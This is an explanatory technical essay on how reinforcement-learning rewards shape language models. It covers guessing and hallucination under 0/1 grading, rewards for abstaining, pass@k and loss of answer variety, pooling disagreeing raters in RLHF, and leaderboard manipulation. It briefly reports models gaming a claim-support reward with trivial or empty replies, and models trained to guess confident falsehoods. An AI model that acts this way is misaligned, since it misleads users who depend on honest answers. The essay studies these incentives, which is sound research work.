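Averaging can hide rare disasters, but it also causes trouble when nothing worse than a wrong answer is at stake. RLVR usually scores a response 1 if an automatic check accepts it and 0 otherwise. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R(x,y)$ is the score, the expected score on that prompt is

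$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

which is simply the total probability of all the correct responses. It is linear in the policy, so moving one percentage point of probability from a wrong response to a right one always adds 0.01, and nothing else about the policy matters. "I don't know" earns as little as a confident falsehood. A model that can solve a problem in one way scores the same as a model that can solve it in twenty.

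Deployers often care about both differences, and a perfect checker would not help with either. Scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer can discourage guessing. Variety is harder to reward because the value of one attempt can depend on what the other attempts contain.

### Why guessing pays

Under 0/1 scoring, a model with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering gives the higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that picks a random date for a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, which still gives a higher average score than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, abstaining never maximizes its expected score under this kind of grading.

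Their remedy is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is the confidence the deployer requires. Answering then earns

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive exactly when $p > t$. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 needs 3 and 0.9 needs 9. If the support company thinks wrong instructions do three times as much harm as right ones do good, its assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, and otherwise pass the customer to a person.

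Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its confidence threshold. A single model can then be best at every threshold, whereas if the threshold is hidden, a model that answers more often will be best for some values and one that abstains more often will be best for others. They accept that the ideal penalty for errors depends on the application and its users, so the thresholds in a public test will be somewhat arbitrary. Hedged answers and clarifying questions also fit badly into a scheme of right, wrong and "I don't know".

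### From grading to hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces some of these even when the training text contains no errors. Their proof turns the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They show that the model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice the classifier's. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that the classifier could use. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

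Kalai and colleagues use grading to explain why these falsehoods survive later training. Of the ten popular benchmarks they surveyed, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and software repair. The exception, WildBench, uses ratings from 1 to 10, but under its guidelines an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Developers who tune their models to these tests, or release whichever version scores best, will favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues think a few extra tests for hallucination would not change that while the main leaderboards reward guessing. *Nature* published a revised version of the argument in May 2026, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

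OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the same research, compares two released models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, although it is wrong almost three times as often. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

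The comparison shows a mismatch in the measure, but it can't show why o4-mini guessed, because the two models differ in many other ways. Other evidence from released models is mixed. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. But OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the o1 models to reason at length, so training of that kind does not always produce more guessing. There is a good argument linking grading to hallucination in released products, but nobody has tested it by changing the grading alone.

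Ignorance explains only part of the guessing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured whether each model leaned towards answering or abstaining before it produced its first token. When they compared a random answerable question with a random unanswerable one, the models leaned more strongly towards answering the answerable question about 81% of the time. Yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, on average. A small classifier that read a few of the models' internal components chose correctly between answering and abstaining more often, by 12.2 percentage points. The models therefore held information about what they could not answer but did not fully use it, and a better reward could train them to use more of it.

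### Paying for "I don't know"

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested how the score for abstaining changes a model's behaviour. They gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a variable score $r$ for "I don't know". If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $2p - 1$ on average, which is better than abstaining only when $p$ is above $(1+r)/2$. The table gives that threshold and the results for two small models on medical exam questions, which offered four answers plus "I don't know".

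| Score for "I don't know" | Confidence needed | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The thresholds predict these results fairly well. A random choice among four answers is right 25% of the time, and neither model abstained at that threshold. Granite was right on 47% of questions before training, and it went from rarely abstaining to mostly abstaining as the threshold passed 47%. A model that could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would behave in much the same way, but would change more abruptly. Qwen was more accurate before training and changed more gradually. Since only one number in the reward differed between rows, this is good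 evidence that the score for abstaining controls guessing, although the test set had only about 100 questions.

When Qwen learned to abstain, it lost almost one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. Before training, when it had to answer everything, it got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. After training with a score of 0.3 for abstaining, it got 48.0% right and 10.3% wrong. If a deployer counts a right answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −1, the total rises very little, from 35 points per 100 questions to about 38. If a wrong answer counts as −3, the total rises from −30 to 17.

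A reward also can't reinforce something the model never does. On open-ended maths problems, Granite output "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, and with reinforcement learning alone the rate was zero. Jha and colleagues then began with supervised training in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and its right answers from 46% to 35%.

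Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) rewarded abstaining more generously in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their method, Binary RAR, gives a response 1 point if it contradicts none of the retrieved web documents and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore scores the same as a correct answer, and by the arithmetic above a model should answer only if it is certain. The KL penalty keeps the model answering because it penalizes dropping answers the original model would have given.

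The researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on PopQA, a set of factual questions. It abstained on 55.2% of them, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When told to guess anyway, the model did as well as it had before this training, so it had not forgotten the answers. In the biographies it wrote, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

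Binary RAR depends heavily on the KL penalty. With a weaker one, the model produced very short, uninformative replies that contained nothing to contradict. When the reward was instead the share of claims that the documents support, models could raise it with trivially true statements. Training on that reward lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a test of general helpfulness from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under Binary RAR.

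### One attempt or many

The other weakness of 0/1 scoring appears when a deployer can use several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

In a hypothetical set of ten problems, the Broad model solves each one half the time. The Narrow model always solves six and never solves the other four.

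| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.996 |
| Narrow | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training on the expected score favours Narrow. A deployer who can try twice and recognise a correct answer should prefer Broad.

No fixed rule for scoring single attempts can rank all models the way pass@8 does. Suppose one model always solves problem A and never B, and another always solves B and never A. Averaged over the two problems, each has a pass@8 of 0.5. A third model imitates one of them at random on each attempt, so it solves each problem half the time and has a pass@8 of 0.996. But under any fixed rule, its expected score is midway between those of the other two, so it can't beat both. Ranking models by pass@8 is therefore another violation of the independence axiom. In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) use the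 name "set reinforcement learning" for objectives like this, where the value of an attempt depends on the others that come with it.

### How training narrows a model

Even when a model is always right, the training objective does not determine how varied its answers are. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that a policy maximises the RLVR objective whenever it puts all its probability on correct responses. A policy that always gives the same correct solution therefore scores 1, as does one that spreads its probability evenly over all correct solutions.

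Random sampling breaks the tie in favour of whatever is already common. If a model uses one correct method 40% of the time and another 10% of the time, eight rollouts contain the first method 3.2 times on average and the second 0.8 times. Every correct rollout gets the same reinforcement, so the common method receives four times as much in total. In the simplified model of Lochab and colleagues, the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio between two correct solutions $y_1$ and $y_2$ is

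$$\eta\, A^{+} K \,\big[\pi(y_1 \mid x) - \pi(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A^{+}$ the advantage of a correct response and $K$ the number of rollouts. The wider the gap, the faster it grows. Once a solution is much rarer than one in $K$, it seldom appears in the rollouts and rarely gets reinforced.

Lochab and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with three correct outputs. GRPO concentrated on the one that was most likely at the start. When all the outputs began equally likely, it concentrated on whichever one happened to come up most often in the early samples.

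This narrowing does not by itself lower pass@k on the problem where it happens, because pass@k depends only on the total probability of a correct response. It can hurt performance on new problems where the favoured method fails. For example, a programming model that has learned to use only one library will fail when that library is unavailable. Pass@k can also fall because training makes correct answers to some other problem less likely, and most of the recent dispute is about such losses.

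### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In 2025, Yue and others reported that RLVR raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large $k$, across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task. Given enough attempts, the original models solved more problems than the trained ones. Yue and others took this as evidence that RLVR does not extend a model's reasoning ability and mostly makes the model more likely to use the ability it already has.

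In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the original model rarely solves. If a correct solution has a probability of 0.2%, the original model has about a 40% chance of finding it in 256 attempts, but a group of eight training rollouts misses it 98.4% of the time. When all eight fail, the problem contributes almost nothing to the GRPO update. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same parameters and can make the rare solution even less likely.

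In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of variety to training that continues after there is little left to gain. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 20 passes through its training problems, with eight rollouts per problem. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost 1, so further training on that problem can barely raise it. By the end, about 64% of the training went to problems that the model had solved in at least seven of eight rollouts. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

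A fall in the total can therefore hide some real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues followed problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Some of these apparent gains may be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. More convincing evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers updated the model only on problems with no successful rollouts. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's, even though these updates could only make wrong answers less likely, since there were no right ones to reinforce.

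Agents that work over many turns give stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. Zhu and colleagues found that their trained agents stayed ahead of the original models on all four tasks as the number of attempts increased. The original model gave the trained agents' individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own, but the trained model gave whole successful runs vastly higher probability than the original did. Training seems to have taught the agents to string together steps that the original model could already take but would almost never have put in the right order by chance. The trained agents' advantage shrank or disappeared when they had few turns.

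Yue and others' conclusion is therefore too broad if it means that RLVR can never add abilities. Their measurements still matter to a deployer, because a model that learns to solve some new problems but can no longer solve a larger number of others is worse for anyone who samples it hundreds of times.

### Training for many attempts

A direct remedy is to train on pass@k itself. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) shows how to do this from $n$ rollouts. A correct rollout gets a reward of $k/n$, and a wrong one gets $k/n$ multiplied by the chance that $k-1$ of the other rollouts, picked at random, include a correct one.

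With eight rollouts and $k=4$, training for pass@k gives the correct rollout a lead of 0.286 over the wrong ones if the model solves the problem once. The lead falls to 0.014 if the model solves it four times, and to zero with five or more successes. Ordinary training gives a lead of 0.125 in every case. Training for pass@k thus moves effort from problems the model solves often to those it solves rarely.

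Walder and Karkhanis, who work at Google DeepMind, trained two models with different values of $k$ and tested them on MATH problems.

| Model and value of k in training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, k = 1 | 22.2% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, k = 8 | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, k = 1 | 51.2% | 55.4% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, k = 8 | 48.6% | 59.0% | 61.9% |

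In both models, ordinary training was better for a single attempt and training with $k=8$ was better for many. This controlled comparison shows that the choice of objective can reverse which model a deployer should want. Changing $k$ during training could improve both single-attempt and many-attempt performance, so the trade-off is not fixed.

Yu argued in 2025 that pass@k is better as a diagnostic of how widely a model explores than as a training objective. The gradient lends this some support. On a single problem,

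$$\nabla\, \text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\, \nabla p$$

so pass@k training pushes in the same direction as ordinary training and changes only how hard it pushes. If no rollout succeeds, it has nothing to reinforce either. A fall in pass@k can warn a developer that the model is narrowing, but maximising pass@k does not tell the model where to look for new solutions. The counter-argument is that shifting effort towards hard problems is useful in itself. Walder and Karkhanis found that it restarted learning on difficult sets of problems where ordinary training had stalled.

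Other remedies reward or protect variety directly. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for favouring some correct solutions over others, which improved pass@64 on one maths competition by up to 10 percentage points while keeping pass@1 competitive. Hamid and colleagues score a set of attempts by multiplying its average return by a measure of its variety, then give every attempt in the set the same credit. This encourages exploration, but it also means an unusual failure can earn as much credit as the successful attempts in its set. Their method solved more configurations than standard training, though mostly in small simulated worlds.

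*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changes the KL penalty. The usual version averages over responses from the policy being trained, so a method that the policy has stopped using adds almost nothing to the penalty. If the original model splits its answers equally between two methods and training removes one, the usual penalty never exceeds 0.69. The reverse version averages over the original model's responses. It reaches about 6.2 when the lost method's probability falls to one in a million, and keeps growing as the probability falls further. The paper applies this stronger penalty only to problems that the original model almost always solves, and applies no penalty to harder ones. The resulting models scored higher than GRPO-trained models on both pass@1 and pass@k. Models trained in the standard ways could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved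 before.

Researchers disagree about how to handle hard problems in training. Zhou trains normally on problems that the original model solves at least once in eight attempts, and keeps the policy close to the original model on the rest. Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the damage to pass@256 to further training on problems with at least one success, so they shift effort towards problems with none. Both approaches improved on ordinary training, which suggests that researchers have not yet settled the main cause of the losses.

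### Which deployers want which model

A deployer should care about pass@k rather than pass@1 mainly when someone can tell which attempt is right. A programmer with a good set of tests can run 50 attempts and keep one that passes, and a mathematician with a proof checker can do the same. Wrong guesses waste only computing time, so they want a model that tries varied approaches, and an answer of "I don't know" is of little use to them.

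A customer of the support company usually gets one set of instructions and can't judge them before following them. Eight different suggestions wouldn't help, even if one of them were right. The customer needs a high chance of a correct first answer, and an honest refusal when that chance is low. The same applies to an agent that can delete data, since it can't undo a failed attempt.

Majority voting falls between these cases. It needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one among the samples, so a rare correct solution that would raise pass@k does not help. Some narrowing can therefore help a deployer that uses majority voting, provided the model narrows towards the right answer.

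A company that sells one model to all these customers can state in each prompt the confidence it requires, if training has taught the model to follow such instructions. Lost variety is harder to restore on request. Developers can make a model's sampling more random, but Zhou's analysis predicts that this will not bring back a solution once training has driven its probability close to zero.

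## Fitting one reward to people who disagree

RLVR takes its scores from an automatic check, but RLHF takes them from people, who often want different things. Developers pool all their raters' choices between pairs of responses, usually without telling the reward model who made which choice, and fit one score $r(x,y)$ for each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

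$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Developers then look for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, by minimising

$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons, $y^+$ is the response the rater chose and $y^-$ is the one the rater rejected.

This formula has only one $r$, so it cannot represent two raters with different tastes. If they give opposite answers, the model treats the difference as chance. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) makes this assumption explicit by listing raters' subjective criteria, and the different importance raters attach to them, as sources of noise around one "latent true value".

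Fitting one reward to all raters is reasonable when they are estimating the same thing, such as whether a summary is accurate. When they want different things, the fitted reward describes the tastes of somebody who doesn't exist. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang call this person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025).

### A majority against a higher average

Suppose the support assistant can answer a common question in two ways. Reply A is a single command to paste, and reply B explains each step. 60% of customers prefer A by 3 units of utility, and 40% prefer B by 6. Each customer chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, so the first group picks A with probability $\sigma(3) = 0.953$ and the second with probability $\sigma(-6) = 0.002$. The pooled win rate for A is

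$$0.6 \times 0.953 + 0.4 \times 0.002 \approx 0.573$$

The fitted reward is therefore higher for A by $\ln(0.573/0.427) \approx 0.29$. But customers' average utility is higher with B by $0.4 \times 6 - 0.6 \times 3 = 0.6$. Training favours A even though no customer made a systematic error, and more data would not change this.

This happens because the logistic curve is nearly flat at both ends. Doubling a preference from 3 units to 6 only raises the chance of choosing the preferred reply from 95.3% to 99.8%. If the second group preferred B by 60 units instead of 6, the pooled win rate would hardly change.

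### Three or more responses

A single reward fitted to everyone's comparisons gives the higher score to whichever of two responses wins more often. With three or more responses, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative from the set being compared.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for the case where data is unlimited and every response can have any score. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which requires

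$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\Pr(y \succ z)\big]$$

for every response $y$, with $z$ drawn from the same set. The right side is the Borda count of $y$. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the consequences with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to all their pairwise choices, with blue set to zero, gives the scores below.

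| Colour | Comparisons won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Blue | 6 of 10 | 0 |
| Green | 2 of 10 | −1.24 |

Red gets the highest fitted score. The scores imply that 58% of people would choose red over blue, but only two of the five (40%) do. The model cannot match all three win rates at once, and beating green every time raises red's score.

Green is nobody's favourite, but it affects which colour wins. Without green, blue wins by three votes to two. Blue also wins if green appears in comparisons less than half as often as each of the other colours. A developer who generates a different mix of candidate responses can therefore get a different ranking from the same raters.

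Language models make this worse by producing many paraphrases of one answer. Adding near-copies of a response can change the scores of unrelated ones, just as adding a second shade of green would widen red's lead. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. The result then depends on how someone chooses to measure the similarity of two responses.

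With enough data, DPO's implied reward also ranks responses by Borda count, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). But many developers collect several labels for each pair of responses and keep only the majority label. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majority contests each response wins. Blue beats both other colours, so it comes first under this rule.

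### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) connects the Borda result to RLHF. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following.

Their main example is a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on feedback pooled from all users teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly, but a few lose information they need to afford college.

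The paper shows that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile across the raters' individual rankings, so it doesn't reflect how strongly each rater prefers the response. A response that would change someone's life and one that is merely that person's favourite both count as near the 100th percentile.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling still recovers the ranking by average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild further condition. Ordinary carelessness may produce deviations like these, but disagreement about the Pell Grant doesn't, because people's utilities differ far more over it than over most other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover this ranking from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

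Raters also gain an incentive to lie. If two of the three people who prefer blue claim to like green more than red, red falls to five wins and blue comes first with six. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a countermeasure by Kleine Buening and others that fits several rewards and takes their median to limit how much a rater can gain by lying.

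Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to detect hidden context by outputting a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. With one version of the method, the response itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they mixed the two. The method thus detected the conflict without labels showing which instructions applied.

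They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
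| Single score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, both, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response by the bottom of its distribution, which penalises answers that one set of raters would strongly dislike. Learning a distribution and then averaging it made the problem worse. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave.

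### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss from pooling as distortion. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and assume that a user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x) - u(y)))$, where a larger $\kappa$ means more consistent choices. Distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 3 means that average utility may be only a third of what was achievable.

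Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose $\kappa = 5$, and about 5% of users value response $a$ at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 95% value $a$ at 0 and every other response at 0.02. Every response then wins half its comparisons against every other, so no method can identify $a$ from one comparison per user, even though $a$ has an average utility of 0.048 and the others have 0.019.

The ratio of about 2.5 is the best that any method can guarantee at $\kappa = 5$ with one comparison per user. As $\kappa$ grows, the best guaranteed ratio approaches $\kappa/2$. The table compares methods for large $\kappa$, with and without a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model.

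| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | about $\kappa/2$ | about $\kappa/2$ |
| Nash learning | about $\kappa/2$ | about $\kappa/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about $\kappa$, at most of order $\kappa^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ |

Nash learning from human feedback uses comparisons between responses instead of a single score. The goal is a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time, on average, over those of any other permitted policy.

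The exponential result for RLHF comes from an example with three responses. Most users value $c$ highly, $a$ slightly and $b$ not at all, while a tiny minority values only $b$. Nearly all the comparisons involve $c$, and both $a$ and $b$ almost always lose to it. The minority gives $b$ slightly more wins than $a$, so the fitted reward scores $b$ above $a$. This ordering matters when the reference model almost never produces $c$, the highest-scoring response, because the KL limit then leaves the policy with only $a$ and $b$, and RLHF trains it to produce $b$. If the developer samples the two responses in a pair in a correlated way, the distortion of RLHF can be unbounded even at a fixed $\kappa$.

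This construction requires a large gap between the responses people compared and those the reference model produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, analyses RLHF with a cap on the size of the fitted rewards. It shows that this method is close to optimal on average when the two sets of responses come from the same distribution, with a moderate loss otherwise. RLHF developers often meet this condition by having raters compare responses from the model they are about to train. The exponential bound therefore seems more relevant to reusing old comparison data than to typical training.

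### Overruling a unanimous vote

The Borda result assumes that every response can have its own score. A real reward model scores all responses with shared parameters, so that it can score new ones. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features. They proved that fitting these rewards with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with a wide range of similar losses, can fail two basic tests. One is Pareto optimality, which requires the fit to rank $a$ above $b$ if every rater does. The other is pairwise majority consistency, which requires the fit to agree with the majority on every pair if some reward of the permitted form does.

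A reward fitted to raters who disagree can contradict a preference they all share. Suppose the reward adds up points for brevity and politeness. 60% of raters like short replies, 40% like long ones, and all of them like politeness a little. In the first pair, one reply is one unit shorter than the other, and 60% choose it. In the second pair, one reply is two units shorter and one unit more polite, and the same 60% choose it.

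A 60% share corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, so the first pair makes a unit of brevity worth 0.41. Two units should then be worth 0.81, but the gap in the second pair is also 0.41. The fit can match both pairs only if politeness is worth −0.41. We then add a third pair with the same number of labels, in which the replies differ by 0.01 units of politeness and everyone picks the politer one. This difference is too small to change the fit much, so politeness ends up worth −0.30 and the politer reply still gets the lower score.

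Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It uses majority contests but satisfies every unanimous preference first. They also proved that a linear rule that uses only majority verdicts must sometimes fail Pareto optimality, so collecting several labels and keeping the majority label doesn't solve the problem. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a more practical algorithm, which violated the two conditions less often than the standard linear fit on synthetic and real preference data.

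These theorems prove that bad cases exist but don't estimate how common they are. Halpern and colleagues report that later work by Hollender and Kraiczy extends the unanimity failure beyond linear rewards. But developers often train a reward model's features along with its final layer, which gives the model more freedom than the linear setting allows.

### Preference collapse

Policy training can amplify a small lead in the fitted reward. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy is

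$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 51% of raters prefer A to B, so A's reward is 0.04 higher, and the reference model produces each 50% of the time. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives A 51% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gives A 60% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.01$, 98%. With no penalty, it always gives A.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. It can happen even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. The reference model also adds bias. If it gave A 90% of the time, a policy trained with $\beta = 1$ would still give A about 90% of the time, even though 49% of raters preferred the other answer.

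They replace the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which rewards unlikely responses. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which reproduces the 51–49 split. A version of this method reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Whether a deployer should want a model's answers to match the proportions of raters who prefer each one depends on why the raters disagree. Matching makes sense for a request to suggest a drink. But if 49% of raters are wrong about which command erases a disk, the deployer wants the correct answer every time.

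### Evidence from raters and trained models

Raters often disagree. Xiao, Li and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two influential 2022 projects, which compared raters with each other or with researchers. These rates don't show how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness and how much from different values. If each pair of responses has one label from one anonymous rater, a population with firm but opposing preferences can produce the same data as one in which everyone is equally unsure.

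Newer datasets record more about who prefers which responses. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links the ratings of 1,500 people to detailed profiles, includes samples representative of the UK and US populations, and focuses on controversial and value-laden prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a larger dataset, Community Alignment, in which 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, and the median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM.

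The Community Alignment paper also found a problem that arises before ratings are pooled. Models tend to give such similar responses to a prompt that raters' choices reveal little about what they want or where they disagree. The researchers therefore deliberately generated varied candidate responses, which made differing preferences easier to learn.

Minority preferences seem harder for models to learn. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, cites findings that models systematically mispredict minority raters even when they predict the majority well.

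*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, a controlled experiment comparing a pooled reward with separate rewards learned for different kinds of preference. Separate rewards raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The data contained no noise, so careless rating cannot explain the pooled reward's failure. Real raters don't fall into such clean groups, so the gain would probably be smaller with them.

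There is no known case of anyone tracing a released model's failure to pooling different people's feedback, and Halpern and colleagues name none in their survey. The closest is a hypothesis in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that chatbots sound like "the safe average" partly because Borda-style fitting favours answers that few people dislike. Safety training and bland example answers could also produce this style. OpenAI attributes the GPT-4o episode to the kind of feedback it used, not to combining feedback from different people.

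### Leaderboards that use the same formula

Borda's weaknesses are easier to see in public rankings of finished models. Sites such as LMArena let users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, then use the votes to fit a Bradley–Terry score to each model. Gölz and colleagues note that their bounds also apply to these rankings, so the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than one further down.

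*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily someone could manipulate such a ranking by adding fake votes, prompts or models to a dataset of over 100,000 real LMArena votes on 55 models.

| Manipulation | Method | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Vote to hurt the target model's rivals, even in contests without the target | 20 places |
| Strategic nomination | Enter up to 10 copies of another model that makes the target look good | 15 places |
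| Strategic prompting | Write prompts in a language where the target does best | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | | 45 places |

Strategic nomination raises a target model's ranking by adding copies of a model that loses to the target but beats its rivals. In one case, adding ten copies moved the target from 19th place to 4th. Strategic prompting is hard to call cheating, since every vote can be honest. Prompts in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd place to 18th.

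The effect also appears without manipulation. Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models from the data and checked how the remaining models ranked. Removing a family could move an unrelated model by one to four places, and removing the same number of votes at random explained only part of the shift.

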